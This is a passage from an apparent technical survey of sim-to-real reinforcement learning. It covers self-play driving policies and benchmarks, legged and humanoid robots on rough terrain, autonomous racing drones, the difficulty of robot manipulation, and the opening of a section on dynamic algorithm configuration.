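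The researchers also added some deliberately bad drivers. Up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake hard for no reason. Traffic lights change at random intervals, and in a fifth of episodes they are all off. The roads come from eight artificial CARLA maps, which the researchers stretched, sheared and mirrored into 128 variants.

Gigaflow limited red lights to 10 seconds in training because reinforcement learning discounts later rewards, which could make running a longer light worthwhile. With Gigaflow's discount factor of 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds, a 10-second wait reduces the value of everything that follows by about 3%, and a 60-second wait reduces it by about 18%. The policy has no memory of how long it has been waiting, and in tests it also waited at much longer lights.

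Most driving is uneventful and teaches the policy little. After each round of simulation, the training program therefore discarded the steps whose outcomes were close to its predictions, which made up about 80% of the total. This more than doubled the training speed. In a smaller experiment, a policy trained without this filter also levelled off at a clearly lower score on one CARLA benchmark.

The researchers then ran one policy on three established simulators, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training it further on any of them. CARLA's routes last several minutes and include staged hazards, such as a pedestrian running into the road. The nuPlan and Waymax tests start from moments in recordings of real city traffic and last 8 to 14 seconds.

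| Test | Best earlier method | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 90 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 92 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 83 | 92 |
| nuPlan, Val14 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | 94.3 | 99.2 |

All scores are out of 100. The Gigaflow team produced the CARLA figures for earlier methods in its own runs and devised the Waymax score, which combines progress, collisions and leaving the road. Each earlier method was designed or trained for one of the simulators, which makes Gigaflow's lead more impressive.

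The policy's score may be close to the highest these tests allow. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The researchers watched all 187 and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In about 42% of the collisions, the vehicle was already touching something, usually a pedestrian, when the scenario began.

The results are weaker evidence of robustness to unfamiliar conditions than the term "zero-shot" suggests. The policy had trained on CARLA's maps, so mainly the traffic was new in the CARLA tests. The nuPlan and Waymax maps were new, but the other vehicles started from recorded positions and then had their speed set by versions of the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model. The policy therefore coped with new cities and unfamiliar rule-based drivers, but these tests did not include human drivers who could react to it.

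In a different test, 50 copies of the Gigaflow policy shared a map and averaged 17.5 years of driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). For comparison, the researchers cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States.

That comparison shows that the policy makes very few mistakes of its own when traffic behaves predictably, but not that it is safer than a person. For this test, the researchers switched off the random disturbances to the vehicles' movement, used regular traffic lights and gave every driver cautious reward weights. They also raised the number of decisions per second from about 3 to 15 and made vehicles appear 10 cm larger on each side to leave a safety margin. Every vehicle was driven by the same cautious policy, whereas human drivers share the road with people who are drunk, tired or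 looking at their phones.

Gigaflow's policy, which learned without any human data, scored 0.62 on a test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recordings of human drivers. The recordings themselves score 0.72, and a policy that keeps every vehicle still scores 0.50, so Gigaflow's driving is somewhat humanlike.

### An attempt in Tartu

In August 2026, Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu published a similar system, which they eventually want to run on a real car in their city. They trained two types of network, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. On CARLA's Leaderboard routes, their policies scored 30 and 29, compared with Gigaflow's 93.

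The two policies scored low for different reasons. CARLA's score is the share of a route that the car completes, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every violation. The first policy completed only 56% of each route on average. The second, a transformer, completed 84%, but its violations cut its score by more than half. Across all three sets of routes, the transformer had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, which the researchers describe as broadly similar to Gigaflow's record.

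Many of the violations reflect a difference in rules. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the researchers gave no reward for stopping. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, the car had no one to give way to. In another 24%, it gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

The reward penalised a car for touching a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. The policy learned to run red lights without penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving around the line. This behaviour accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected. In the other 84%, the light changed after the car had crossed the line, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training simulator did not.

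Gigaflow rarely ran red lights, although its reward was very similar as far as Sisask and colleagues can tell. They have no explanation for the difference. They suggest penalising a car for driving through the junction while its light is red, whichever lane it uses. More varied training would not remove this loophole, because driving around the line earns the same reward in every version of the environment.

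The study is also an unusually clear example of randomisation helping. The car in the training simulator carried out steering and acceleration commands exactly, whereas a CARLA car responds in a more complicated way. Policies trained only with exact responses steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress in CARLA. The researchers then multiplied every command in training by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1, chosen separately for each vehicle. Policies trained with this small variation could drive in CARLA. A policy that can't rely on an exact response has to adjust its commands to how the car actually moves, and this helps even though the factors do not reproduce CARLA's physics.

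The Tartu policies trained on far less simulated driving than Gigaflow and never on CARLA's maps. Sisask and colleagues suspect that this is why the cars sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns. The study shows that the general recipe is not enough to reach Gigaflow's scores, which also depend heavily on the details of the reward and the amount of training. It differed from Gigaflow in too many ways to show that the original result was wrong.

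A further test showed that self-play can hide a policy's failure to follow right-of-way rules. The researchers set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a yield line would collide if neither slowed down. Copies of the policy drove both cars and never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters, even though it had priority. Making the yield lines invisible changed the outcome of only one encounter. The copies shared a way of deciding which car went first, but it did not seem to depend on the yield line. Human drivers would expect the car on the side road to wait for the car on the main road.

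### Testing policies among unfamiliar drivers

The benchmark BehaviorBench, which *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* introduced in May 2026, measures how policies cope with drivers who behave differently. It contains 1,000 random scenarios from recorded Waymo traffic and 1,000 chosen for their difficulty, such as merges, blocked lanes and turns across oncoming traffic. A policy drives one car, and the tester chooses who drives the others:

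- the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model
- a self-play policy trained with PPO
- SMART, a network that imitates human driving
- a replay of the recorded vehicles, which do not react
- aggressive, normal or cautious versions of a reward-conditioned policy, or a mixture of them.

A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise the score depends on comfort and on how well the car keeps to its lane.

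The clearest result, mentioned earlier, is that a self-play policy with a simple reward did worse among rule-based drivers than among copies of itself. In the difficult scenarios, it caused collisions about ten times as often among rule-based drivers, and more training did not steadily reduce this rate. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane keeping, increased the difference.

Some of the difference may come from the traffic itself, since cars that avoid collisions well make the road easier for everyone. The scores support this, because changing the surrounding traffic from self-play cars to rule-based ones also lowered the score of a rule-based planner, which had not been trained with any other cars. In the difficult scenarios, the planner's score fell by 17%, from 29.1 to 24.0, while the self-play policy's fell by 22%, from 59.5 to 46.7. The collision rates are better evidence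 of overfitting, because the self-play policy's rate was lowest in self-play traffic and highest among replayed vehicles, which never brake to avoid a car in their path.

The cautious version of the reward-conditioned policy collided slightly more often than the normal version when driving among rule-based drivers. The researchers think hesitating in dense traffic can create dangerous situations.

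*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* also explains why high scores on older benchmarks may mean little. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner, considers 15 ways of following its lane, assumes that everyone else keeps a constant speed for four seconds, and picks the best option that avoids a collision. It cannot change lanes, yet it scores 92.1 on nuPlan's Val14, less than two points below Gigaflow. On interPlan, which adds roadworks, accidents and jaywalkers to nuPlan scenes, it scores about 42.

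The researchers credit Gigaflow's reward conditioning with narrowing the generalisation gap. Random reward weights produce many kinds of driver in the simulator, so the policy can't adapt to just one. The drawbacks they see are that the approach needs an enormous amount of training and that developers have to choose ranges for all the weights instead of tuning a single reward.

Their explanation fits Gigaflow's low collision rate of 0.43% in Waymax, where the other cars were rule-based, but the Tartu results suggest it is incomplete. The Tartu policies also trained with random reward weights, yet the better one collided in 2.2% of the same kind of scenarios. Less training, smaller networks or narrower ranges of reward weights could each explain the higher rate, and nobody has yet tested them separately.

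### Adding human data

Self-play policies do not necessarily drive like people, because many driving conventions can earn the same reward for arriving safely. For example, cars could avoid collisions by all driving on the left, even in a country where people drive on the right. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads. Its method rewards the policy during self-play for actions to which a large model of human driving assigns high probability.

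Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, found that very little human driving is enough. They first trained a small network $\tau$ to imitate recorded drivers. They then trained the policy $\pi$ by self-play, with a penalty for acting differently from that network:

$$\text{loss} = \text{PPO loss} + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_o\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big( \tau(\cdot \mid o) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid o) \big) \right]$$

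The penalty compares the probabilities that the two networks give to each action after observation $o$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The policy earns one point for reaching its goal and loses one for colliding or leaving the road, so it has to learn everything else about how people drive from the human data.

The policy trained without human data caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios when driving among replayed human traffic. Training with thirty minutes of human recordings reduced this to 0.7%, and three hours reduced it to 0.6%. The rate with 30 hours was 0.8%, within the margin of error, so the additional data brought no clear benefit. A model trained purely by imitation on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenarios.

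With 30 minutes of data, however, the policy left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, up from 0.6%. The share of drives that reached the goal without a collision or road departure barely changed, from 96.7% to 96.8%. Hitting another car is usually worse than clipping the edge of the road, so the change may still be an improvement overall. The replayed drivers could not react to the policy, so the test measures whether it fits in with what people did, but not how they would respond to it.

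### Adding hazards and different road users

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the company Applied Intuition, use no human driving data in *TerraZero*. They simulate streets from real maps and add parked cars, roadworks, crashed vehicles, jaywalkers and several kinds of rule-based driver, in a new mixture for each episode. The rule-based drivers force the policy to deal with cars that are not copies of itself. Wu and colleagues also randomise reward weights and vehicle responses, as Gigaflow does.

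TerraZero scores 94.2 on Val14 and 70.9 on interPlan with the same trained network. The best earlier planner on interPlan scored 63.7, and its results show how easily developers can tune a system to one test. With 15 candidate paths, it scored 92.3 on Val14 but 42.0 on interPlan. With 60, it reached 63.7 on interPlan but did slightly worse on Val14.

The interPlan result is strong evidence that practising rare hazards helps, but weaker evidence about hazards nobody has thought of. Wu and colleagues note that interPlan's situations resemble those in their training. Their simulator also includes drivers based on the Intelligent Driver Model, which nuPlan also uses for traffic. To show that the policy can cope with unfamiliar drivers, they would have to test it with driver types it has not trained with, as BehaviorBench does.

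TerraZero transferred well between maps. In a separate study, Wu and colleagues trained policies on different cities and datasets and tested each policy on all the other cities and datasets. Scores depended much more on where a policy was tested than on where it was trained. The policies drove on the left where the lanes required it, without a specific reward for doing so.

Road users can also differ in how they move. Gigaflow's pedestrians are very small vehicles that steer like cars, so they cannot step sideways or turn on the spot. *SHRED* (2026) trains drivers, cyclists and pedestrians together but gives each type its own way of moving, rewards and kind of destination. TerraZero does something similar when it simulates whole traffic scenes. On a test of realism, its vehicles score 0.740 against 0.741 for those of *SPACeR*, but its pedestrians and cyclists score 0.688 against 0.729. Human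 data may therefore be more useful for pedestrians and cyclists, whose habits are harder to express as a reward.

### Combining learned and rule-based driving

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* proposes a less resource-intensive remedy that uses the rule-based planner for ordinary driving. At each step, the planner scores its 15 candidate paths. If all of them would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the system switches to the self-play policy. It simulates that policy's most probable actions for one second and picks the highest-scoring one.

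| Planner | Val14 | interPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based (PDM-Closed) | 92.1 | 41.7 |
| Self-play with a simple reward | 67.2 | 42.1 |
| Rule-based and self-play combined | 92.5 | 43.2 |
| Gigaflow | 93.8 | not reported |
| TerraZero | 94.2 | 70.9 |

On BehaviorBench, the combination of the self-play policy and the rule-based planner beat each of them alone in nearly every type of traffic. In the difficult scenarios with rule-based drivers, it scored 48.5, compared with 46.7 for the self-play policy and 24.0 for the rule-based planner. Most of its advantage over self-play on Val14 comes from smoother driving and larger safety margins. It gained only about one point on interPlan, so a fallback planner was no substitute for training on unusual hazards.

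A hybrid is also easier to inspect, because engineers can read the rules that decide when the learned policy takes over. But those rules depend on a forecast in which all other road users keep a constant speed. If another driver brakes sharply, the planner may reject a safe path or accept a dangerous one, and the learned policy takes over only if the planner rejects every path.

### From simulated traffic to a real car

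All the driving results above come from simulators or recordings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they would need to apply methods for crossing the reality gap before making any claims about physical driving. Sisask and colleagues consider their collision rates too high for a real car and have not yet reported a drive in Tartu.

Of the physical experiments in the earlier sections, SPiDR's remote-controlled race car is the closest to autonomous driving. It tested whether a policy could control a small vehicle without an exact model of its physics, but not whether it could drive through a junction with other drivers. Commercial robotaxis do this every day, but their records describe complete systems and can't be credited to these research policies.

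The simulators give the policy a list of other road users' positions, whereas a real car has to work these out from cameras and other sensors, which can miss a cyclist behind a van. Gigaflow's policy did well on the nuPlan and Waymax scenes, which partly test this. The scenes come from real sensor recordings and include hidden objects and wrong or missing traffic-light states, but software had already turned the recordings into lists of objects. Sisask and colleagues assumed perfect detection throughout and plan to add hidden objects and sensor errors to their training.

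Another option is to train a policy that drives directly from images. Simulating realistic camera images for billions of kilometres would take far more computation than moving rectangles on a map. *SHRED* describes TerraTransfer, a system that avoids much of this computation by connecting a finished self-play policy to a vision network that has already learned to interpret images. The system needs no recordings of expert drivers. The policy learns to drive in the simpler simulator, but the car can still misjudge a scene if the vision network represents it differently from the simulator.

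Within minutes of the first drive on a physical car, engineers would see whether the policy steers smoothly with the car's real delays and whether 10% variation in training was enough. A few days in traffic might reveal habits that confuse people, such as stopping for a car that should be giving way. Crashes that happen once in several hundred thousand kilometres would almost certainly not appear in such a short trial, so a clean record would be very weak evidence that the policy avoids them.

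## Legged, flying and manipulating robots

The driving policies in the previous section have run only in simulation, but researchers have run learned controllers on real robots in mud, in tunnels and on race tracks. Walking robots have to cope with unfamiliar ground, racing drones with errors in their position estimates, and robot arms with objects of unknown weight, shape and friction. Transfer from simulation has progressed most in walking and is hardest in handling objects.

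### Walking by touch

In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to cross rough ground without cameras, using only joint sensors and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures acceleration and rotation. A policy with these inputs did not learn to walk in a reasonable time through reinforcement learning alone, so the researchers trained in two stages.

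They first trained a *teacher* policy that received facts only a simulator can supply: the height of the terrain at nine points around each foot, the contact forces, the friction and any pushes on the body. The teacher compresses these facts into a short list of numbers $\bar{l}$ and chooses an action $\bar{a}$. A *student* policy then learns to reproduce both from the recent history of the robot's own sensors, by minimising

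$$\left\| \bar{a} - a \right\|^2 + \left\| \bar{l} - l \right\|^2$$

where $a$ and $l$ are the student's versions. As in Rapid Motor Adaptation, the learner controls the simulated robot during this stage, so its training includes its own stumbles.

The training terrain consisted of hills, steps and stairs, and became harder as the policy improved. The training program scored each terrain by the share of time the robot moved in the commanded direction at more than 0.2 m/s. It favoured terrains that scored between 50% and 90%, which were neither too easy nor too hard.

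All of this simulated ground was rigid, but the real robot walked through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water. It never failed in the forest tests, whereas an older hand-designed controller often did. A plausible explanation is that a robot without sight senses different hazards in similar ways, as a foot that stops early, sinks or slides. When a front foot caught on a 16.8 cm step, for example, the policy lifted it up to 22.5 cm on the next attempt, compared with 12.9 cm on flat ground, although nobody had programmed this reflex. The robot could also climb 13.4 cm steps with a 10 kg load, nearly a quarter of its weight, even though training had never included a load.

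The policy then controlled two ANYmals in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US government contest in which robots search underground spaces and nobody may physically help them. It completed four 60-minute missions without a failure. Its main weakness was that it had no vision. Lee and colleagues note that it would walk off a cliff if commanded to, and that it had to walk cautiously because it detected obstacles only by touch.

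### Adding sight that can fail

Cameras and laser scanners let a robot plan its steps, but they often produce wrong maps outdoors. Depth cameras can fail to measure snow, tall grass looks solid, and an overhanging branch can appear as a wall. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) therefore trained ANYmal's student policy with deliberately corrupted maps. In 60% of episodes the map had ordinary noise, in 30% it had large height errors, and in 10% it contained almost no useful information.

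The student is a recurrent network with a gate that controls how much of the map it uses:

$$b_t = g(b'_t) + \alpha_t \odot m_t$$

Here $b'_t$ summarises the body sensors, the map and the memory, $m_t$ holds the features of the current map, and $\odot$ is element-by-element multiplication. The network calculates $\alpha_t$ from $b'_t$, and each value in $\alpha_t$ is between 0 and 1. When these values are near zero, the robot walks almost as if it had no map.

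When the robot stepped on a foam block that looked solid, its estimate of the ground height started at the top of the block, dropped as the foot sank, and stayed low after the foot lifted. With its sensors covered, the robot bumped into the first stair, then raised its feet and climbed. With working sensors, it reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, while the blind policy began to fail at 20 cm.

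The policy also exploited an error in the simulator. The researchers had first modelled stairs as a grid of heights, which cannot represent a vertical wall, so the front of each stair sloped slightly. The policy learned to use this slope and transferred poorly to real stairs, so the researchers built the simulated stairs from boxes instead, which removed the slope.

ANYmal completed a 2.2 km mountain hike with 120 m of climbing in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner's estimate for people. It never fell, though people had to refit a detached shoe and swap the batteries. In the final of the DARPA contest, four ANYmals covered more than 1,700 m without a fall, and their team won.

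Hidden ground remained a danger because the sensors could not detect what lay beyond a ledge, and the policy tended to act as if the surface continued. The mapping network in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) instead marks hidden areas as uncertain until the sensors can detect them. With this system, a newer ANYmal crossed two loose beams separated by gaps, an obstacle absent from its training. Four-legged robots have also become faster over obstacles. The robot in *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) crosses stairs, gaps and fallen branches with one policy, and briefly reaches 6 m/s when it drops from a height.

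### Humanoids on stairs and stepping stones

A humanoid has less room for error because it often stands on one foot. On a stair 25 cm deep, a 22 cm foot has 3 cm to spare. Some earlier results depended on laboratory equipment. In *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025), motion-capture cameras tracked the humanoid GR-1, and its policy used a terrain model made in advance.

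Humanoids now cross obstacles using onboard sensors. The Unitree G1 did so in *RPL* (2026) and *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026), the Noetix E1 in *STEP* (2026) and *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors and Geometric Support for Extreme Humanoid Parkour* (2026), the AgiBot X2 in *SSR* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and a robot called Omni in *SOLO* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026). All the policies were trained in simulation and ran on the robots without further training.

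| Source | Test on the real robot | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| *STEP* | Stairs, platform, gap, stepping stones | 98 of 100 |
| Sun and colleagues | Seven separate terrains | 69 of 70 |
| Yu and colleagues | Stairs, gaps, platforms | 115 of 120 |
| *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors* | Single obstacles | 29 of 30 |
| *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors* | Several obstacles in a row | 4 of 5 |
| *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion* | Stepping stones, stairs, gaps, beams | 37 of 40 |
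| *RPL* | 50 m course, there and back | 6 of 10 |

The obstacles differ too much to rank the systems using the table, but it does suggest that long courses are harder than single obstacles. This is expected, because a robot that clears each obstacle 98% of the time, independently of the others, completes a course of 25 obstacles only about 60% of the time. In the *RPL* trials, a single misstep anywhere on the slope, stairs or stepping stones ended the attempt.

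Two of the robots have nevertheless walked much farther outdoors. Yu and colleagues' robot covered 1.3 km of stairs, platforms, rough ground and grassy slopes in 40 minutes without a reset. Sun and colleagues' robot covered 1.5 km without a reset or physical help, while a person steered it with a joystick. Each result is a single successful run, and a robot that falls once an hour on average still has about a 51% chance of walking for 40 minutes without a fall.

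Several tests went slightly beyond the training range. Yu and colleagues trained on gaps of up to 80 cm. The real robot crossed these in 19 of 20 trials and a 90 cm gap in 17 of 20. The policy in *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors* succeeded in 13 of 15 trials on obstacles with heights 1 to 3 cm outside its training range. Performance therefore seems to decline gradually near the edge of the range, though these trials are too few to show how fast.

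### Why humanoids still fall

A policy can succeed in simulation with footholds that are too marginal for the real robot, where a small error can make the foot miss the edge. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) tested a humanoid policy with and without training that discouraged it from stepping on edges. In simulation, both versions crossed a deep gap at least 99.9% of the time. The real robot succeeded in eight of ten trials with the training and three of ten without it. The simulation results did differ in landing area, which was 0.84 with the training and 0.21 without it.

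Yu and colleagues train a legged robot's policy with feedback on each foothold before the foot lands. A second network predicts where each moving foot will come down, and the reward depends on how much of the sole the ground there would support. The policy can then learn which part of the swing led to a bad foothold, instead of receiving a penalty only on contact.

The robot also has to locate terrain edges accurately. Sun and colleagues found that earlier mapping networks blurred these edges because they compressed the whole scene before reconstructing it. Their network estimates the height of each map cell with a separate query to the sensor data. This reduced the average height error in simulation from 7.6–9.3 cm to 2.3 cm, and raised success on difficult stepping stones from at most 3% to 96%.

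Copying a teacher creates a further problem. Two actions can be equally close to the teacher's choice, but one may lead to a state in which the student has no idea what the teacher would do. Sun and colleagues therefore subtract the disagreement at the *next* step from the reward:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} - \beta \left\| a_{t+1}^{\text{student}} - a_{t+1}^{\text{teacher}} \right\|^2$$

Reinforcement learning takes later rewards into account, so the student learns to avoid actions that cause disagreement several steps later.

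A policy trained with ordinary domain randomisation can still fail on soft ground. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tested a humanoid called TOCABI walking across a gym mat 6 cm thick. The robot fell with every policy trained by varying physical parameters, regardless of random seed, but crossed the mat with every policy trained with disturbances to the joint torques. Varying the parameters of a rigid floor never makes it soft, whereas a torque disturbance can push the robot off balance in ways that resemble soft ground. ANYmal coped with mud after training on rigid ground, but it had four legs, a memory and much rougher training terrain, any of which could explain the difference.

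Sensing is the other common weakness. Reflections in strong sunlight can still distort the depth images in Yu and colleagues' system. Touch can partly compensate on regular terrain. The robot in *STEP* climbed and descended 15 cm stairs backwards in all 20 trials, although its camera could not see the stairs behind it.

### Swift: fitting the errors of one drone

A simulator for drone flight doesn't need to model contact, but drones move so fast that small errors in their position estimates can cause a crash. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) presents Swift, a drone that races through square gates using only its onboard camera, IMU and computer. Conventional software and a gate-detecting network estimate its position, and a small policy network converts this estimate into thrust and rotation commands.

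The policy first trained for 50 minutes in a simulator with perfect position estimates. The researchers then flew the real drone around the track for about 50 seconds in total, while motion-capture cameras recorded its true position. They used the recordings to model two kinds of error.

The drone's acceleration differed from the simulator's in a largely repeatable way. The researchers corrected it by looking up the five most similar moments in the recordings and averaging their errors:

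$$a_{\text{real}} \approx a_{\text{sim}} + \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \Delta a_i$$

The errors in the position estimate were more random, so the researchers fitted *Gaussian processes* to them. These statistical models can generate many plausible error curves that vary smoothly over time, as real drift does. The researchers then continued training the policy in a simulator with both corrections.

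Kaufmann and colleagues used real flight data to train their drone policy, Swift, instead of randomising the drone's physics. In simulated tests with realistic aerodynamics or sensing errors, Swift did better than a policy trained with domain randomisation, which could not complete a single lap. The comparison favoured Swift because only Swift had real flight data. The alternatives improved when they also received the model of sensing errors, but only Swift reliably completed the track.

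Swift raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track. It won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest time, by half a second. Four of its ten losses followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in the other two it was slower. Swift could not detect its opponent, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind.

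These races tested Swift under the conditions it was fitted to. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift can fail if the lighting or the look of the track changes, and they did not train it to recover from a crash. Human pilots handle such changes and crashes much better.

### Racing in an unfamiliar hall

Swift's developers used motion capture to measure their drone's errors, and developers without it cannot measure errors the same way. *On Your Own* (2025) shows the effect of losing these measurements. Its racing drone beat professional pilots in an arena with measuring equipment but was only competitive with a champion in an arena without it.

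The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League banned such equipment from its April 2025 competition. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning drone, which had a single camera and an IMU. Training varied the simulated drone's physical parameters, by 40–50% for most policies. Crashes often shifted the camera's angle, so after a crash the team flew a lap or two with a cautious policy and adjusted the assumed angle until the predicted gates matched those in the images. An error of 2° shifts the predicted position of a gate 10 m away by 35 cm, and the gates were only 1.5 m wide.

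The drone completed two laps in 16.56 seconds, reached about 100 km/h and knocked out three human world champions. The official results list no finishing times for the champions in their heats against it. The fastest human time in the other knockout heats was 19.14 seconds.

Flying faster reduced reliability. The safest policy took about 23 seconds and succeeded in 88.4% of 43 flights, with most of its mishaps caused by hardware or unfinished software. A policy that took about 17 seconds succeeded in five of seven flights. It crashed twice because sharp turns exceeded the accelerometer's range, making the readings very inaccurate. The team changed the software to use accelerations predicted by a model of the drone whenever this happened, and the next three flights succeeded.

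In simulation, by contrast, all the policies succeeded about 90% of the time, even with every parameter varied by 30%. The simulator predicted lap times well but crashes poorly, because it did not model errors in the position estimate. In Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*, co-author Guido de Croon explains that training used a physics simulator without images. This made training fast but did not expose the policy to the kind of error that caused real crashes.

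In the next match, a best-of-nine final in January 2026, the human pilot MinChan Kim narrowly beat an autonomous drone from the team TII Racing, according to ITWeb's press release *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). Khaleej Times' Arabic report *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره* adds that the score was 4–4 when the drone hit a gate in the last race and could not recover. Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the team, told the newspaper that unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera and that turbulence from a nearby drone can make the aircraft lose control.

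Other drones also remain a problem. In 2025, the MonoRace drone flew into a competitor because it could not detect other drones. At the 2026 event, four autonomous drones started a race together. Two hit gates almost at once, a third spiralled off course, and the fourth finished.

### Why handling objects is harder

Robot arms work largely through contact, which simulators represent poorly. Real surfaces deform under pressure, their friction changes with speed, and they switch between sticking, slipping and separating. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that simulators save time by replacing these effects with a few contact points, simplified friction or virtual springs. A simulated hand may then hold an object that a real hand would drop. Walking robots also make contact, but a foot mostly has to press on a surface that stays still.

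Objects vary in ways that leave no single safe action. Suppose a gripper lifts a bottle of mass $m$ between two fingers. Friction has to carry the bottle's weight, so each finger must press with a force of at least

$$N = \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

To hold a 0.5 kg bottle, the gripper must press with at least 4.1 N if the friction coefficient is 0.6, and 8.2 N if water on the surface reduces it to 0.3. A policy that always presses with 5 N drops the wet bottle, while one that always presses with 10 N holds it but may crush a paper cup. The braking car had a cautious option that was safe on both roads, but the gripper has none, so its policy has to identify the object or react to the first sign of slipping.

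At 5 N per finger, the wet bottle slides about 2 cm in the first tenth of a second and nearly 8 cm in the first two tenths. A gripper with touch sensors might react in time to catch it, but one that relies on a camera and a slow network probably would not.

Appearance also matters more for robot arms than for walking robots. Many walking policies receive only the shape of the ground, so a new carpet pattern does not affect them. An arm usually has to find a particular object among others, in changing light. Simulated objects also tend to be less detailed than real ones. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a robot trained with idealised shapes can collide with details missing from the model. Soft objects such as cloth and cables make the problem worse, because most robot simulators treat objects as rigid.

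Long tasks make these difficulties worse, because each step starts from wherever the last one left the object. The Rubik's cube hand and the peg-inserting arm described earlier performed fixed tasks with known objects, so their successes are weak evidence that an arm could unpack a bag of unfamiliar groceries.

### From a demonstration to a day's work

The field trials described here were research tests and competitions, and nobody depended on the robots to do a job. A robot that inspects a factory every day has to keep working as its feet wear down, its joints loosen and its camera gets dirty. During its hike, ANYmal lost a shoe and ran out of battery, and people fixed both problems.

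Several of the robots are on sale, but this does not show that their standard controllers can match the research policies. A buyer would need to know how many hours the robot works between interventions, including repairs and resets as well as falls. Success rates per obstacle do not give this figure, and neither does the length of the best run, since researchers show the run that went well.

The policy also handles only part of the robot's job. In the 1.5 km walk, it decided where to put the feet while a person chose the route. This division suits current systems because a person can steer around hazards that the policy would not recognise. But it means that a successful walk is evidence about the robot's balance and footing, not about whether it could find its way or notice that a route had become unsafe.

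### What makes transfer easier

An accurate physics model helps most when the remaining error is small enough to measure. Less than a minute of flight data was enough to correct Swift's simulator for one track. No comparable recording could cover every object in a kitchen, because each object has its own weight, shape and friction.

Fast feedback helps if the robot can still undo the error. A walking robot that slips can often catch itself with the next step. A drone flying at 28 m/s covers 1.1 m during a delay of 40 ms, so it may reach a gate before a correction has any effect. A slower drone is therefore more robust, even with the same policy and sensors.

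Development is faster when failures are easy to recover from. A team that can pick up its robot after a fall can test a policy, find the simulator's error and train again the same day. Drone crashes are more disruptive, since even a minor one can shift the camera. A robot arm that drops a plastic block loses a few seconds, but a dropped glass leaves a hazard that someone has to clear up. Developers can therefore learn a lot from tests with blocks, but the results only partly apply to glasses.

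A fallback helps if it does not depend on the part that has failed. ANYmal can walk by touch when its map is wrong, and the MonoRace drone can use a model of its motion when its accelerometer fails. But ANYmal cannot detect a cliff by touch before stepping off it, and the drone's estimated position drifts until the camera sees another gate. In one flight with badly corrupted images, the drone flew more than 25 m without a usable image and passed through a gate, but it hit the next one.

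## Controlling the settings of running algorithms

A policy can also adjust the settings of a running program. These settings affect how quickly the program finishes or how good its answers are, and their best values often change during a run. The main difficulty is usually unfamiliar problems rather than an inaccurate simulator.

### Fixed values, schedules and learned policies

The DACBench paper on dynamic algorithm configuration introduces a library of such control problems and uses neural network training as an example. An optimiser changes the network's weights in steps, and a setting called the learning rate determines their size. Large steps make fast progress at first, but later steps have to be smaller or they overshoot the best weights.

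Engineers often choose one value for a setting by trial and keep it for the whole run, or they write a schedule, such as one that halves the learning rate at regular intervals. A schedule doesn't respond to what happens during the run, so it halves the rate even if the network is still far from trained. Some hand-written rules do respond, such as a classic one that enlarges the steps when more than a fifth of recent attempts succeeded and shrinks them when fewer did. But experts have to invent such rules for each algorithm.

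*Dynamic algorithm configuration* learns the rule from many training runs. Researchers had tried this since at least 2000, and Biedenkapp and co-authors gave it its name and standard form in 2020. They describe it as a contextual MDP:

- The state consists of the program's internal statistics, such as the quality of its best solution so far.
- The action is a new value for one or more settings.
- The reward reflects running time or the quality of the solution.
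- The context is the problem instance $i$ that the program has to solve.

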